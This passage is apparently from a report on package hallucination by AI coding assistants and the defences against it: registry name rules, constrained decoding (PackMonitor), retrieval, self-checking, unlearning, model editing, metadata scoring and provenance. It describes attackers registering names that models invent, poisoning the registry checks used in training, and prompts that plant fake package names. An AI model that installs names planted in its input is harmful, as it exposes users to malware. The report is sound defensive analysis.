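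Both registries also compare new names with existing ones. On npm, a new name can't differ from an existing one in punctuation alone. Because react-native exists, nobody can publish reactnative or react_native, although anyone can use such a name after their own account's prefix. PyPI treats easily confused characters, such as the letter o and zero, as the same. Since 2025, it has also automatically flagged likely typosquatting when someone creates a project.

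The reviews of Churilov's original list give a rough idea of how much these rules help. Churilov first counted 109 Python names on that list and later 121. PyPI's security team reported that its prohibited names and normalization left 41 of them open to registration, so PyPI's rules already blocked roughly two thirds. That share may not hold for his corrected list, because the original included correct import names and a few existing packages. Socket ruled out six of the 18 npm names: the four Ember names, one package that already existed and one placeholder.

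Stricter similarity rules would block more invented names, but also more honest publishers. The registries already hold so many names that almost any short one resembles another. Churilov found that 81 of the 104 names that all five models invent were within two single-character edits of a registered package, and he concluded that a match this loose is not very informative. Developers already complain about the current rules. *PyPI – Package name "too similar" to an existing project* describes how PyPI refused the name multisearch for a small search utility without identifying the conflict. Pkg Stats' *can-i-publish* describes a tool built because npm's similarity filter is undocumented and rejects names that appear to be free.

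### Registries or tool makers

Krishna and colleagues argue that registries remain responsible for the quality of what they publish, and that a defence against hallucination doesn't need to become a general security audit. This view has a good practical basis, because a registry that blocks a name protects everyone, including people whose coding tool has no checks and people who copy the command from an old web page. Registries also receive the failed requests for missing packages, so they could see which invented names people try to install most often.

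Registries have little capacity to review new packages one by one. The Python Developer Tooling Handbook reports that people create between 8,000 and 24,000 PyPI projects a month, and that PyPI's safety team is smaller than most companies' on-call rotation. In 2025, PyPI handled 66% of malware reports within four hours and 92% within a day. That is quick for a small team, but an agent can install a package seconds after reading its name. npm prohibits squatting, but its *Dispute Resolution* states that the registry does not actively search for it and that a name in use is not necessarily a valid one.

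Tool makers can act before the installation starts. They know which model wrote the name, whether it came from an import or an install command, and which private registries the project uses. They can also be stricter, because a tool that wrongly flags a new package inconveniences one developer, while a registry that wrongly blocks a name denies it to everyone. So the lookup and the cutoff list fit better in the coding tool. But a tool maker can't stop an attacker from registering a name, and its checks don't protect people who use another tool.

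To stop attackers from registering a frequently invented name, someone must therefore report it to the registry, and the registry must act on the report. PyPI's security team reviewed Churilov's list. npm's security mailbox no longer accepted outside reports, and its support portal sent him to a bug-bounty program that did not suit academic disclosures. He took the npm names to Socket, which could assess them but has no authority to block names on npm.

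## Steering the model towards real names while it writes

A registry lookup can only check a name after the model has written it. Researchers have also tried to make models invent fewer names. They block names that are not on a list during generation, put real names in the prompt, ask the model to check its own answer, or retrain it. Blocking gives the strongest guarantee, but it only ensures that the name is on the list.

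### Blocking names that are not on the list

*PackMonitor* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) relies on the fact that a registry has a finite list of package names. A language model writes in tokens, which are short pieces of text such as words, parts of words or punctuation marks. At each step, it gives every token in its vocabulary a score, called a logit, and a formula called softmax turns the scores into probabilities. PackMonitor changes some of the scores before the model picks a token.

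A parser follows the text as the model writes it, because restricting the whole response to package names would make ordinary sentences impossible. It separates prose from code blocks and, inside a code block, install commands from other code. The restriction starts when the parser reaches `pip install`, applies to every name on that line, and stops at the line break.

PackMonitor turns the package list into an automaton, in effect a character-by-character map of all listed names, and uses it to determine which tokens may come next. Each position on the map stands for the characters written so far, and arrows lead to the characters that can follow. A token often has several characters, so PackMonitor traces each candidate through the map one character at a time. If it reaches a character with no arrow, it sets the token's logit to minus infinity. Softmax makes a token's probability proportional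 to *e* raised to its logit, so a blocked token's probability is exactly zero.

Suppose the list contains only flask, flask-cors and fastapi.

| Written so far | Allowed next | Blocked, for example | Can the name end here? |
|---|---|---|---|
| (nothing) | f, fl, flask, fast | pandas, django | No |
| fl | a, ask | ash, ow | No |
| flask | -, -cors | -auth, s | Yes |
| flask- | c, cors | auth, login | No |
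| flask-cors | (no further characters) | s, -auth | Yes |

The model can end a name with a space or a line break only where the last column is "yes". It can't stop at "flask-", because no listed package has that name.

Now suppose the developer wants a login page. The model has written "flask" and gives "-auth" a logit of 4, "-cors" 2 and a line break 1, with everything else negligible. Without PackMonitor, the probabilities are about 84%, 11% and 4%, so the model will probably write flask-auth, which is not on this list. PackMonitor blocks "-auth", which raises "-cors" to 73% and the line break to 27%. The most likely result is now flask-cors, which lets pages on one website send requests to another and doesn't handle logins. The developer would have seen an error when installing flask-auth, but won't see one with flask-cors.

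The same thing can happen with the full list. One of the paper's examples is google-protobuf, which resembles the real import path google.protobuf, but the package is called protobuf. Once the model has written "google-", PackMonitor can't delete it, so the model has to finish with a listed name that begins that way.

### What the zero hallucination rate covers

Liu and colleagues tested PackMonitor with a list of 706,618 PyPI names on five open models from 2023 and 2024, each with 6.7 to 8 billion parameters. In the main benchmark, HFuzzer, a second model writes tasks designed to provoke invented names. PackMonitor reduced the share of package mentions that were invented to zero, from between 3.25% and 8.39% depending on the model. The team also tested two of the models on the prompts from Spracklen and colleagues' original study, where PackMonitor cut the rates from 16.14% and 26.28% to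 zero.

These zeros show that the software works, but they also follow from its design, because PackMonitor lets only listed names through and the benchmarks count a listed name as real. The evaluation did not measure whether the names that replaced the invented ones suited the task. Scores on HumanEval, a standard set of programming problems, did not change. HumanEval asks for short functions, which rarely involve an install command, so this result mainly shows that the parser leaves ordinary code alone.

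PackMonitor added only 0.06 to 0.25 seconds per response for four of the five models. It added 0.58 seconds for CodeLlama, which is outside the paper's reported range of 0.05 to 0.3 seconds. CodeLlama also generated about 50% more package names with PackMonitor on (1,514 instead of 1,004), so longer answers may explain part of the delay. Building the automaton takes 4.4 seconds for 700,000 names and 21 seconds for three million, so PackMonitor builds it once and then loads a saved copy, which takes at most 0.25 seconds.

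PackMonitor acts only on `pip install` commands in code blocks, so an invented name can still appear in an import statement, a requirements file or a command written in a sentence. The published grammar also has no rule for options such as `--upgrade` or version limits such as `==2.0`. The evaluation did not include coding agents. These often send commands to the terminal as structured requests instead of writing them in code blocks, so the parser would have to recognize that format too.

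Someone who runs an open model can change its logits at every step. A customer who uses a commercial model over the internet usually can't, so the company running it would have to add the restriction.

If an attacker has registered an invented name and the list includes it, PackMonitor allows it. Liu and colleagues recommend refreshing the list regularly so that new packages become available, but each refresh also adds any packages that attackers have published since the last one. The automaton works with any list, including one limited to packages published before the model's training cutoff or one chosen by a company.

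### Retrieval, self-checking and greedy decoding

Other methods make invented names less likely without ruling them out. Djire and colleagues compared several on their eight small open models in Python, JavaScript, Ruby and Rust. Retrieval searches the registry for packages that seem relevant to the task and adds five to the prompt. In self-checking (Self-Refine), the model criticizes and revises its own list up to five times. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable next token, whereas models normally choose at random in proportion to the probabilities.

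The table shows the average hallucination rate when the models listed packages for a task. The average weights every model equally, so the ordinary Python rate is lower than the 24.7% from pooling all the models' package mentions.

| Language | Ordinary settings | Retrieval | Self-checking | Greedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Python | 22.2% | 11.5% | 19.0% | 19.4% |
| JavaScript | 23.4% | 36.1% | 18.1% | 18.2% |
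| Ruby | 35.1% | 11.7% | 31.9% | 30.3% |
| Rust | 38.2% | 13.3% | 33.4% | 34.7% |
| All four | 29.7% | 18.1% | 25.6% | 25.6% |

Retrieval worked best overall, but in JavaScript it raised the rate by 12.7 percentage points on average and made seven of the eight models worse. The rate for Google's Gemma 3 1B rose from 33.7% to 60.9%. The team suspects the npm search index or its settings, and advises checking them before relying on retrieval for JavaScript. Retrieval did little in the PackMonitor tests, which covered only Python. It lowered DeepSeek-Coder's rate from 8.39% to 5.77%, but the other four models' rates changed by less than a percentage point, and one got slightly worse.

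The effect of self-checking depends heavily on the model. It cut Llama 3.1 8B's rate of invented package names in Python from 24.5% to 10.8%, but raised DeepSeek-Coder 6.7B's from 12.6% to 26.4%. A model that cannot tell real package names from invented ones can replace a correct name with an invented one when asked to check its answer.

Greedy decoding adds no overhead, but the evidence for it is weaker than the averages suggest. For two of the eight models, the paper gives identical rates for greedy and ordinary decoding in all four languages, which is unlikely if one method chooses at random and the other doesn't. For the smallest DeepSeek model, greedy decoding raised the Rust rate from 49.1% to 70.7%.

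Djire and colleagues also tried four more elaborate decoding methods, which compare the model's predictions with those of another model or of its own earlier layers. DoLa raised the average rate to 38.0%. Nudging lowered the rate for several models in JavaScript, where retrieval failed, but when the team used it to generate complete programs, 29% of DeepSeek-Coder 6.7B's Rust programs contained syntax errors.

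### Asking the model to confirm each package

*Investigating Security Implications of Automatically Generated Code on the Software Supply Chain* (Li and Gao, 2025) describes a more structured kind of self-checking called Chain-of-Confirmation. The model first lists the packages its code installs and the registry for each. It then answers a separate yes-or-no question about whether each package exists. Finally, it rewrites the code using only the packages it has confirmed. The idea is that models tend to answer an isolated factual question more accurately than they state the same fact in the middle of a longer task.

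Li and Gao tested this on GPT-4o-mini with 20,721 programming questions, and compared it with two single instructions.

| Prompt | Packages named | Invented | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original question | 1,925 | 146 | 7.6% |
| "Don't recommend packages that can't be found" (paraphrased) | 1,398 | 90 | 6.4% |
| "Avoid recommending packages" (paraphrased) | 809 | 46 | 5.7% |
| Chain-of-Confirmation | 1,569 | 57 | 3.6% |

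Chain-of-Confirmation halved the rate of invented packages. It removed 89 mentions of them, but the number of real packages also fell, by 267 (15%). Some of the lost real packages may have been unnecessary, and the study doesn't report whether the new code worked as well as the original.

The model answers the yes-or-no question from memory, so it can confirm a package that it invented. A tool could query the registry instead, using one request per package.

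### Why a low rate can hide useless advice

A model can lower its hallucination rate by naming fewer packages, or by naming well-known ones unrelated to the task. If it answered every question with "requests", a popular Python package for fetching web pages, its rate would be zero.

Djire and colleagues therefore propose a second measure, package utility. They had written each task from the description of a real package. For the measure, they compare that description with those of all other packages in the same language and put the original package and the closest matches into a reference set. Precision is the share of the model's suggestions that are in the set, and recall is the share of the set that the model suggested. Package utility combines the two:

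utility = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Suppose a model suggests four packages, and two of them are in a reference set of five. Precision is 2/4 = 0.5, recall is 2/5 = 0.4, and utility is about 0.44. An empty answer and a list of real but unrelated packages both score zero.

The models scored poorly on utility, averaging 15.5 out of 100 when the reference set contained only the original package and 4.3 when it contained ten. Precision stayed between 13 and 15, so most suggestions were outside the set even when they were real packages. Greedy decoding had the highest utility of the methods ranked, followed by self-checking. The ranking leaves out retrieval, the method with the lowest hallucination rate, so it is unclear whether retrieval also gives useful advice.

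The scores are probably too low, because a suitable package's description can use quite different words. A reference set with only one package also gives no credit for a good alternative. The team tried another reference set, the packages in the code that the same model wrote for the task, and average utility rose to 21.0. But with this set, a model can score well because its list matches its code, even if both rely on the wrong package.

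A model's hallucination rate can improve while its advice becomes less useful. In the PackMonitor tests, combining retrieval with self-checking cut CodeLlama's hallucination rate from 6.27% to 1.30%, but the model named only 231 packages instead of 1,004, less than a quarter as many.

### Prompts that already contain a false name

An agent may read an invented name in a skill file or on a website before it writes anything. Djire and colleagues tested a direct version of this problem by writing prompts that told the model to install and use nonexistent packages. They collected 1,000 package names each for Python and JavaScript that other models had invented, and reused the same names for Ruby and Rust.

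Averaged over the four languages, hallucination rates rose by 20.6 to 58.1 percentage points, depending on the model. (The paper's abstract gives a maximum of 45 points, but its tables and conclusion support the higher figure.) The rate rose most for Gemma 3 4B, one of the better models in the ordinary test, and in JavaScript it went from 14.6% to 88.6%. The prompts told the models to use a false name, so the rates partly measure how readily the models follow instructions. An agent that finds such a name in a long document might be less likely to use it.

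Retrieval or self-checking gave the lowest rate in 29 of the 32 combinations of model and language. Retrieval cut Gemma 3 4B's Python rate from 77.2% to 11.4%, the best result in this test, but no method got DeepSeek-Coder 1.3B's Ruby rate below 87.2%. Methods that change only how the model picks tokens gave little protection, because they contain no information about which packages exist and the false name in the prompt makes the model more likely to repeat it. PackMonitor should still block such a name in an install command, because the list does not depend on the prompt.

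### Changing the model itself

Training can make a model less likely to invent package names, without adding a step when someone uses it. In their original study, Spracklen and colleagues fine-tuned two open models by training them further on examples free of invented packages. Liu and colleagues tested the fine-tuned models alongside PackMonitor and reported that the hallucination rate fell from 16.14% to 2.66% for DeepSeek-Coder and from 26.28% to 10.27% for CodeLlama.

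The models also wrote much worse code. DeepSeek-Coder's HumanEval score dropped from 72.6% to 45.7%, and CodeLlama's from 18.3% to 4.3%. The models followed instructions so poorly that the PackMonitor team couldn't run them on its main benchmark. These results are hard to reconcile with the original study's abstract, which says its countermeasures maintain code quality.

In *LLM Ghostbusters*, Spracklen, Koushanfar and colleagues (2026) tried to avoid this damage with adaptive unlearning. The model answers a set of programming questions, and a program checks each package it names against a saved copy of PyPI. Training then makes the real package names more probable and the invented ones less probable, while keeping all other text close to what the model would have written before. When a question no longer produces invented names, the model rewords it and training continues with the new version,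 so that the model doesn't just memorize the original wording.

The rate fell by 88%, from 21.23% to 2.56%, for a DeepSeek-Coder model with 7 billion parameters. Its average score on four coding benchmarks rose from 67.0% to 68.6%. For a 16-billion-parameter model, the rate fell by 78%, from 27.75% to 6.13%, and the coding score dropped by 4.2 points. When the smaller model was trained with only one of the two kinds of training signal, its rate was around 12%.

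The test was narrow, however. Training started from 20 questions that the team chose because they produced many invented names, and the 40 test questions were rewordings of those 20. The result shows that the effect holds when questions are reworded, but not that it extends to new tasks.

Model editing changes a much smaller part of the model. *Mitigating Package Hallucinations in Large Language Models via Model Editing* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), by a different team from PackMonitor's, presents a tool called BOUND. It calculates which of the model's weight matrices (large tables of numbers) most affect its preference for invented names over real ones. It then selects five and trains small additions to them, leaving the original numbers unchanged. The additions take up 731 kilobytes on average, compared with about 14 gigabytes for a fully fine-tuned copy.

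The team edited three open models using batches of 50 prompts that had often led to invented names. The table gives averages for the three models.

| Task | Before | After | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Listing packages, prompts used for editing | 44.6% | 9.0% | 79.9% |
| Listing packages, new prompts | 44.2% | 15.3% | 65.4% |
| Writing install commands | 33.4% | 22.0% | 34.0% |
| Writing code | 26.2% | 22.8% | 12.8% |

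The new prompts are a better test of generalization than the ones in the unlearning study, because they describe different tasks. But most of the benefit disappears when the model writes code, which is what people usually ask a coding assistant to do. BOUND's training examples were lists of packages, and invented names in code often appear in import statements.

The comparison also shows that a rate of zero can be misleading. Full fine-tuning and an older editing method called ROME both reduced Llama 3.1's rate of invented package names for install commands to zero, but the edited models had also stopped naming real packages.

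### When attackers register the answers

Unlearning and BOUND's editing both use PyPI to decide which names are real, so an attacker can make a name count as real by publishing a package under it.

Suppose a company trains a model to prefer real package names, and uses npm to check which names are real. Before Eriksen registered react-codeshift on npm, this training would have made the model less likely to suggest that name. Today the check would label the name as real, and training would make the model more likely to suggest it. The check would also label an attacker's package as real if it were registered on npm.

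Spracklen and colleagues call this oracle poisoning and note that nothing in the training process would reveal it. They recommend using a saved copy of the registry that someone has checked for such registrations. BOUND has a simpler safeguard. It counts a package as real only if the package had a release before the model's knowledge cutoff, much like the cutoff list that Krishna and colleagues propose.

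So far the number of wrong labels would probably be small, since people had registered only about 1% of the invented names from Churilov's test. But an attacker doesn't need many, and would choose the names that models suggest most often. Mistakes are also harder to undo in a trained model than in a list. A tool that uses a list can delete a malicious package's name as soon as the registry removes the package, while a trained model stays more likely to suggest that name until someone retrains it.

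### Small open models and current frontier models

Nearly all these results come from open models with 1 to 16 billion parameters. The exception is Chain-of-Confirmation, which Li and Gao tested on GPT-4o-mini, a small commercial model from 2024. Djire and colleagues chose small models partly because they invent more names, and partly because some of the decoding methods need two models in memory at once.

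The methods may help less when a model is already good. Mistral 7B had the lowest overall hallucination rate of those eight models, and retrieval raised its average rate slightly, from 15.9% to 17.1%. In Python, its rate barely changed. Blocking, by contrast, works the same way on a model of any size, if the company that runs the model adds it.

Churilov tested newer commercial models without web search or registry access, and none of the defence studies tested a current frontier model that could look up package names as it worked. Such a model could check a specific name before writing it, which is more direct than being given five possibly relevant packages in advance.

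Schipper found no invented packages in his agents' install commands, which fits the idea that current agents rarely try to install them. He did not report whether the agents had looked the names up. A lookup would not have stopped the agents in the llms.txt study, because the researchers had already registered the names.

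## Judging a package that exists by its age, maintainers and history

The registry's record of an existing package also holds details such as the date of its first release and a link to its source code, and a checker can combine these into a score. Most of these details are easy to fake. Two research teams have tested such scores on packages that models suggested, and neither showed that its score had found a malicious package.

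### What each signal is worth

| Signal | What it may indicate | How an attacker can produce it |
|---|---|---|
| Age | Other people have had time to notice malware | Register the name and wait |
| Number of releases | Someone maintains the package | Upload more versions, which is free |
| Maintainers | Known people are responsible for it | Open extra accounts or take over a real one |
| Downloads | Many people use it | Download it repeatedly with a script |
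| Source repository | Anyone can inspect the code | Link to someone else's repository |
| Distance from popular names | The package isn't an imitation | Choose a less similar name |
| Provenance attestation | The package came from a particular repository | Build it from a repository of their own |

Checking a package's age works best against attackers who strike soon after publishing. Arghire (2026), in *Long-Running NPM Malware Campaign Accumulates 40,000 Downloads*, describes eight malicious npm packages that attackers had published since August 2023. Some attackers also publish a harmless version first, which can gather age and downloads before a later release adds the malware. The Hacker News' *Malicious npm Packages Harvest Crypto Keys, CI Secrets, and API Tokens* (2026) lists 19 malicious packages from one campaign and four "sleeper" packages with no malicious features. TechRadar's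 *Experts warn malicious AI skills are hitting more victims than ever* reports that attackers copied existing agent skills, let the copies collect installs, and then added instructions to steal credentials.

A package's version number is even weaker evidence than its number of releases, because publishers can choose any version number they like. One of the 19 malicious packages, yarsg, was at version 18.0.1.

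A package can have many downloads even if nobody finds it useful. Lanyado's test package, huggingface-cli, was empty, but it was downloaded more than 30,000 times in three months, according to Root.cz's *Pětina balíčků nabízených AI neexistuje. Útočníci je vytvoří a doplní malwarem*. Agents now add to these counts. *How AI coding tools could amplify software supply-chain attacks* (Adebayo, 2026) cites an estimate by the firm Bloom Security that agents install about 70 packages a month on a typical company computer. Download counts may therefore partly reflect which packages models suggest.

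A package's link to its source repository is just text that the publisher enters, so an attacker can link to a popular project to benefit from its reputation. Larson counts this trick, known as star-jacking, among the attacks that confuse users about a project's trustworthiness.

Someone who takes over a real maintainer's account inherits the project's age, downloads and repository. GitHub, which owns npm, reports that attacks often start with such a takeover.

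In slopsquatting, a package name's similarity to popular names is harder for an attacker to manipulate, because the attacker registers a name that a model has already invented. But only 13% of invented names resembled misspellings of real packages, according to Root.cz's account of the original study by Spracklen and colleagues. Similarity is a stronger signal for the names that all five models in Churilov's study invented, which are often very close to a registered name.

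### A classifier that depends on two facts

Raj and Sahu's agent passes every existing package to a Random Forest, a classifier made of 400 decision trees. Each tree uses a series of yes-or-no tests to reach an estimate, and the forest combines these estimates into a probability that the package is fake.

The forest uses ten features. Eight describe the name:

- its length
- its number of parts
- whether it contains digits
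- whether it repeats a letter three times
- whether it contains words such as "super" or "magic"
- whether it contains generic words such as "helper"
- whether it starts with "py-" or "python-"
- its distance from the nearest of 15,000 popular PyPI names

The other two features are the number of maintainers and whether the record has a GitHub link. Together they account for 82% of the importance, which measures how much each feature contributes to the trees' sorting. The maintainer count accounts for 57.6% and the GitHub link for 24.5%.

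Raj and Sahu then hand-wrote a one-line rule that accepts a package if it has at least one listed maintainer or a GitHub link. They compared the two methods by F1, which combines precision and recall the same way as package utility. Averaged over seven models' suggestions, the rule scored 0.99 out of 1 and the Random Forest 0.98. Requiring both signals cut the rule's score to 0.55, because many real packages lack one of them.

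These high scores come from very small test sets, with only 2 to 12 hallucinated packages for each model. For the two models with two hallucinated packages each, the 95% confidence interval for F1 covered the whole scale, from 0 to 1. An earlier version of the test also reused many package names from the training data, so the classifiers could memorize them. Raj and Sahu found this error and repeated the test with separate names.

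The most important feature, the number of maintainers, also works poorly in practice. PyPI's public interface doesn't list a project's maintainers, so the count is close to zero for most packages unless the checker gets it elsewhere. The hand-written rule then depends mainly on the GitHub link, and an attacker can satisfy it by linking to any repository. Raj and Sahu acknowledge that attackers could imitate honest metadata, but they did not test this. They also suggest adding age, which is not among the ten features.

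### Are the registered lookalikes really suspicious?

The agent flagged package names 179 times, and 90 of those flags were for packages that exist on PyPI. Raj and Sahu call this their most surprising result and conclude that an existence check would have caught only the other half, but this holds only if the 90 flags were correct.

Many probably weren't, because 54 of them were for pil, faiss and the four other names that are also correct import names of well-known projects. If all 54 flags came from correct import statements, existing packages would make up 36 of the remaining 125 flags, or 29% instead of half.

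Many of the scores were also close to 0.5. Of the 14 existing packages that the paper lists by name, eight received a probability of being fake between 0.55 and 0.58. One of these was taskgraph, which the paper links to Mozilla.

A package with a familiar name may be abandoned or, like tabula, have a different purpose. Raj and Sahu mention that the haystack project was renamed haystack-ai. Installing tabula or haystack could be a mistake. But Raj and Sahu did not audit the flagged packages, and their results do not show that pil, faiss, tabula or haystack is malicious.

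### Giving each warning a probability

Hillah and colleagues attach a probability to each warning so that the recipient can decide how much risk to accept. Each rule starts with a prior, an estimate of how often its warnings are right, made before anyone has checked them. The prior is a Beta distribution, Beta(*a*, *b*), which works like a record of *a* correct warnings and *b* false ones, so the starting probability is *a* / (*a* + *b*).

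| Rule | Prior | Starting probability |
|---|---|---|
| Name missing from PyPI | Beta(98, 2) | 0.98 |
| Name missing, and one character from an existing name | Beta(99, 1) | 0.99 |
| Lookup failed | Beta(1, 1) | 0.50 |
| Registered in the past 180 days, with one release | Beta(4, 6) | 0.40 |
| Registered in the past 180 days, with no author given | Beta(3, 7) | 0.30 |
| Registered in the past 180 days, with an empty or one-word summary | Beta(2.5, 7.5) | 0.25 |

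When people check the warnings and find *s* correct and *f* false, the updated figure, called the posterior probability, is

(*a* + *s*) / (*a* + *b* + *s* + *f*)

For a new package with no author, the rule starts at 3/10, or 0.30. One false warning lowers this to 3/11, about 0.27, and 20 false warnings lower it to 3/30, or 0.10. The paper gives 0.13 for the last figure, which doesn't match its formula. The prior for missing names changes more slowly because it counts as 100 earlier warnings instead of 10.

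If several rules apply to a package, the system uses the highest of their probabilities. All three metadata rules require a recent registration, so treating them as independent evidence would count that fact more than once.

A build gate is an automated step that can stop a change before it goes into the product. In the paper's example, the gate sends a package to a person for review at 0.20 and blocks it at 0.90. It would block a missing name, and a person would review the new package that has no author. With a single threshold of 0.5, the metadata rules would have no effect at first, because none of them starts above 0.40.

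The paper describes the three metadata priors as engineering judgement. A probability of 0.30 should mean that about three in ten such warnings are right, but there is no data yet to confirm this.

### Ten flags from two packages

The team tested the rules on 1,734 programs, which included the BigCodeBench programs and 600 from prompts that asked for obscure or invented libraries. Adding the metadata rules to the registry rules produced ten extra flags, six for pyzenith and four for chartcraft. Both are real PyPI packages, registered in December 2025 and March 2026, with empty author fields. The prompts asked for both by name, so the models did not invent them.

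Hillah and colleagues stress that they are not calling either package malicious, and neither had a malware record in OSV at the time. An empty author field is weak evidence of malice. Under Python's packaging rules, a project that gives its author's name together with an email address stores both in another field, so many legitimate packages have an empty author field.

The evaluation treated every registered package as real, so all ten flags counted as false alarms. Precision fell from 95.6% to 91.5%, and recall stayed at 88.1%. Even a correct warning about malware on PyPI would have lowered precision, so these figures can't show whether the metadata rules are useful.

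The team also used McNemar's test, which uses only the cases where two detectors disagree. If neither detector tends to flag more than the other, each disagreement is equally likely to go either way. The probability that all ten go the same way is 2 × (1/2)<sup>10</sup>, or about 0.002, which is the paper's p-value.

In this comparison, though, the disagreements could go only one way, because the larger detector contains all the rules of the smaller one and so can add flags but never remove any. The ten flags also come from only two packages, so they are not independent. Counting each package once gives a p-value of 2 × (1/2)<sup>2</sup> = 0.5, which is no evidence of a difference. The paper's introduction calls the result significant, but its discussion of limitations describes both problems and treats the p-value as nominal.

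McNemar's test can show that two detectors differ systematically when each could catch something the other misses, but not which one is right. To find that out, researchers would need to run the score on existing packages that someone had examined and labelled as malicious or harmless, and count how many of each it flags. The score's usefulness would also depend on how rare malicious packages are among the ones models suggest.

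### What provenance proves

A provenance attestation is a signed record of the source repository, exact code version and automated workflow used to build a package. On npm, packages get one automatically if they use Trusted Publishing, which lets a chosen workflow publish without a stored password or token. According to GitHub's *npm trusted publishing with OIDC is generally available* (2025), users can verify where and how such a package was built.

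An attestation is useful when the checker knows which repository to expect, because someone who imitates a well-known package can't produce an attestation from the real project's repository. But if the assistant invented the package name, there is no real project and so no expected repository to compare against. An attacker can build a package with that name in their own repository and get a valid attestation.

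A missing attestation is also weak evidence against a package. The OpenJS Foundation's *Publishing securely on npm* calls Trusted Publishing promising but not yet ready for critical packages, so even careful maintainers may not use it.

Several attacks in 2026 produced malicious packages with valid attestations. In May, attackers published 84 malicious releases across 42 packages from TanStack, a group of JavaScript libraries. According to the SLSA project, which maintains a standard for provenance, the attackers planted code in a build cache that the release workflow later loaded. That code took the workflow's identity token from memory and used it to publish the releases. The attestations correctly named the repository, workflow and branch. SLSA's stricter build level requires isolation that would have prevented the cache attack, but npm's built-in provenance meets only the level below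 it.

In June, an attacker published more than 30 malicious packages from Red Hat's repositories. BoostSecurity's *Trusted Publishing, Untrusted Branch* (2026) explains that the attacker apparently had a maintainer's credentials but could not push to the protected main branch, so they published from temporary branches, at least one of which existed for only about a second. Trusted Publishing checks the repository and the workflow's filename, but not the branch unless the maintainer adds a restriction. The packages' attestations did record the branch, so a checker that accepted only release branches would have refused them.

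That check fails if the attacker can change the main branch. SC Media's *Inside the fourth wave of the Shai-Hulud npm worm* describes such an attack in August on keyv, a library with roughly 127 million weekly downloads. In September, someone used the same kind of access to publish a malicious version of @dforge-core/dforge-mcp. Infosecurity Magazine's *Attackers Abuse npm Trusted Publishing in GHAPPIER Campaign* quotes the security firm CloudSEK: "Provenance attests where an artefact was built, not whether its source was honest."

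### The Trusted Publishing flaw

In October 2026, Bloom Security reported a flaw that could let an attacker publish new versions of someone else's npm package without stealing a password or token. Help Net Security's *npm Trusted Publishing flaw exposed 1,500+ npm packages to takeover* (2026) reports that the exposed packages had more than 10 million downloads in total.

The problem was that npm identified an authorized repository by its name. Suppose a maintainer whose GitHub account is called oldname authorizes the repository oldname/parser, never publishes from it, and later renames the account. An attacker could then register oldname, create a repository called parser, add a workflow with the expected filename, and publish releases that npm would accept. GitHub gives every repository a permanent number and includes it in the workflow's identity token, but npm did not check that number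 until the repository's first successful release. According to The Hacker News' *GitHub Tightens npm Publishing After Flaw Left 1,500+ Packages Vulnerable to Hijacking* (2026), the attack therefore worked only if the authorized repository had never published a version of the package.

A hijacked release would have carried a valid attestation naming the attacker's repository, which had the same name as the maintainer's old one. A checker that compares only names could accept the release if its records still contained the old name. Comparing the permanent ID numbers would avoid this.

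Bloom reported the flaw to GitHub on June 6. On October 2, GitHub announced that unused authorizations would expire after 48 hours, and the first successful release now ties an authorization to the repository's permanent identity. Bloom does not know whether anyone exploited the flaw. Adebayo reports that the firm blocked a customer's agent from installing one of the affected packages, which was vulnerable to a takeover but may not have been hijacked.

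### Suspicious, unsuitable or malicious

A warning about an existing package can mean three different things, and each needs its own evidence.

| Verdict | Evidence needed | Example | Reasonable response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suspicious | A thin or unusual record | pyzenith, a recent package with no author given | Ask someone to look at it |
| Unsuitable | A mismatch between the package and the task | tabula, for reading PDFs | Choose another package |
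| Malicious | Harmful code or behaviour | Version 0.2.21 of @dforge-core/dforge-mcp | Refuse it and report it |

Raj and Sahu's agent uses the label "hallucinated" for both missing names and existing packages with thin metadata. A developer who sees that label on tabula might think the package doesn't exist, or that it contains malware. It would be useful to recommend tabula-py if the task is to read tables from a PDF, but that recommendation can't be based on a metadata score, which doesn't take the task into account.

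The malicious dforge-mcp release had a real project and a valid attestation behind it, so a good record doesn't rule out malware. A poor record doesn't prove malware either, so someone has to examine the code or what it does when it runs.

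## Scanning for malware and holding back new releases

A checker can look a package up in a list of known malware, scan the package's files, or run the package on an isolated machine. New malware is often not on any list yet, so some tools also hold back releases that are only hours or days old, which gives others time to find it.

### Looking up known malware and known flaws

The quickest scan is a lookup in a public database such as OSV or the GitHub Advisory Database. The checker sends a package name and version and gets back any matching advisories, which are notices that a version is malicious or has a known security flaw. For example, GitLab's *MAL-2024-12090* (2024), an advisory for the npm package goji-js-org, contains an identifier, two dates, links to reports and a statement that the package steals tokens and credentials. A lookup takes one network request, or none if the checker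 keeps its own copy of the database.

An advisory exists only after someone has found and reported the problem, so a new malicious release passes the lookup at first. According to SimpMusic's summary of a GitHub post, GitHub published more than 6,500 advisories about npm malware in the year to May 2026, or about 18 a day. The detection rate can't be calculated from this figure because nobody knows how much malware went unreported.

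Some entries in malware lists are also wrong. In *How Effective Are NPM Malicious Package Detectors?*, Guo, Liu and colleagues (2026) collected npm packages that research datasets or public advisories had labelled malicious. Three security experts reviewed 7,787 versions and rejected 1,367 of them (18%) because fewer than two experts saw a recognizable malicious action. The 18% covers several datasets, so it isn't the error rate of OSV or any other single database.

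### The versions that coding agents choose

A lookup can also find vulnerable versions of legitimate packages. Singla, Çakar and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Benchmark for Dependency Decision-Making*, used one to compare coding agents with people. They examined 117,062 dependency changes in pull requests (proposed code changes) from 2,807 popular GitHub repositories. A version counted as vulnerable only if someone had disclosed the flaw before the pull request.

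| | Agents | People |
|---|---|---|
| Dependencies added or updated | 37,574 | 40,110 |
| Had a known vulnerability | 924 (2.46%) | 659 (1.64%) |
| Share of these with a fixed version already available | 86.6% | 83.3% |
| Share of these that needed a new major version to fix | 36.8% | 12.9% |
| Changes that fixed a vulnerability | 826 | 1,975 |

Agents chose vulnerable versions about 1.5 times as often as people. Their mistakes were also harder to correct, because upgrading to a new major version often requires changes to the program that uses it. The agents introduced 98 more vulnerabilities than they fixed, while people fixed 1,316 more than they introduced.

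The team calls the study preliminary, and the agents and people may have been doing different kinds of work. People made nearly ten dependency changes per pull request, compared with fewer than two for agents, so the human figures may include many bulk updates, which tend to fix old flaws. The flaws people introduced were also more often critical (23.3%, versus 12.0% for agents).

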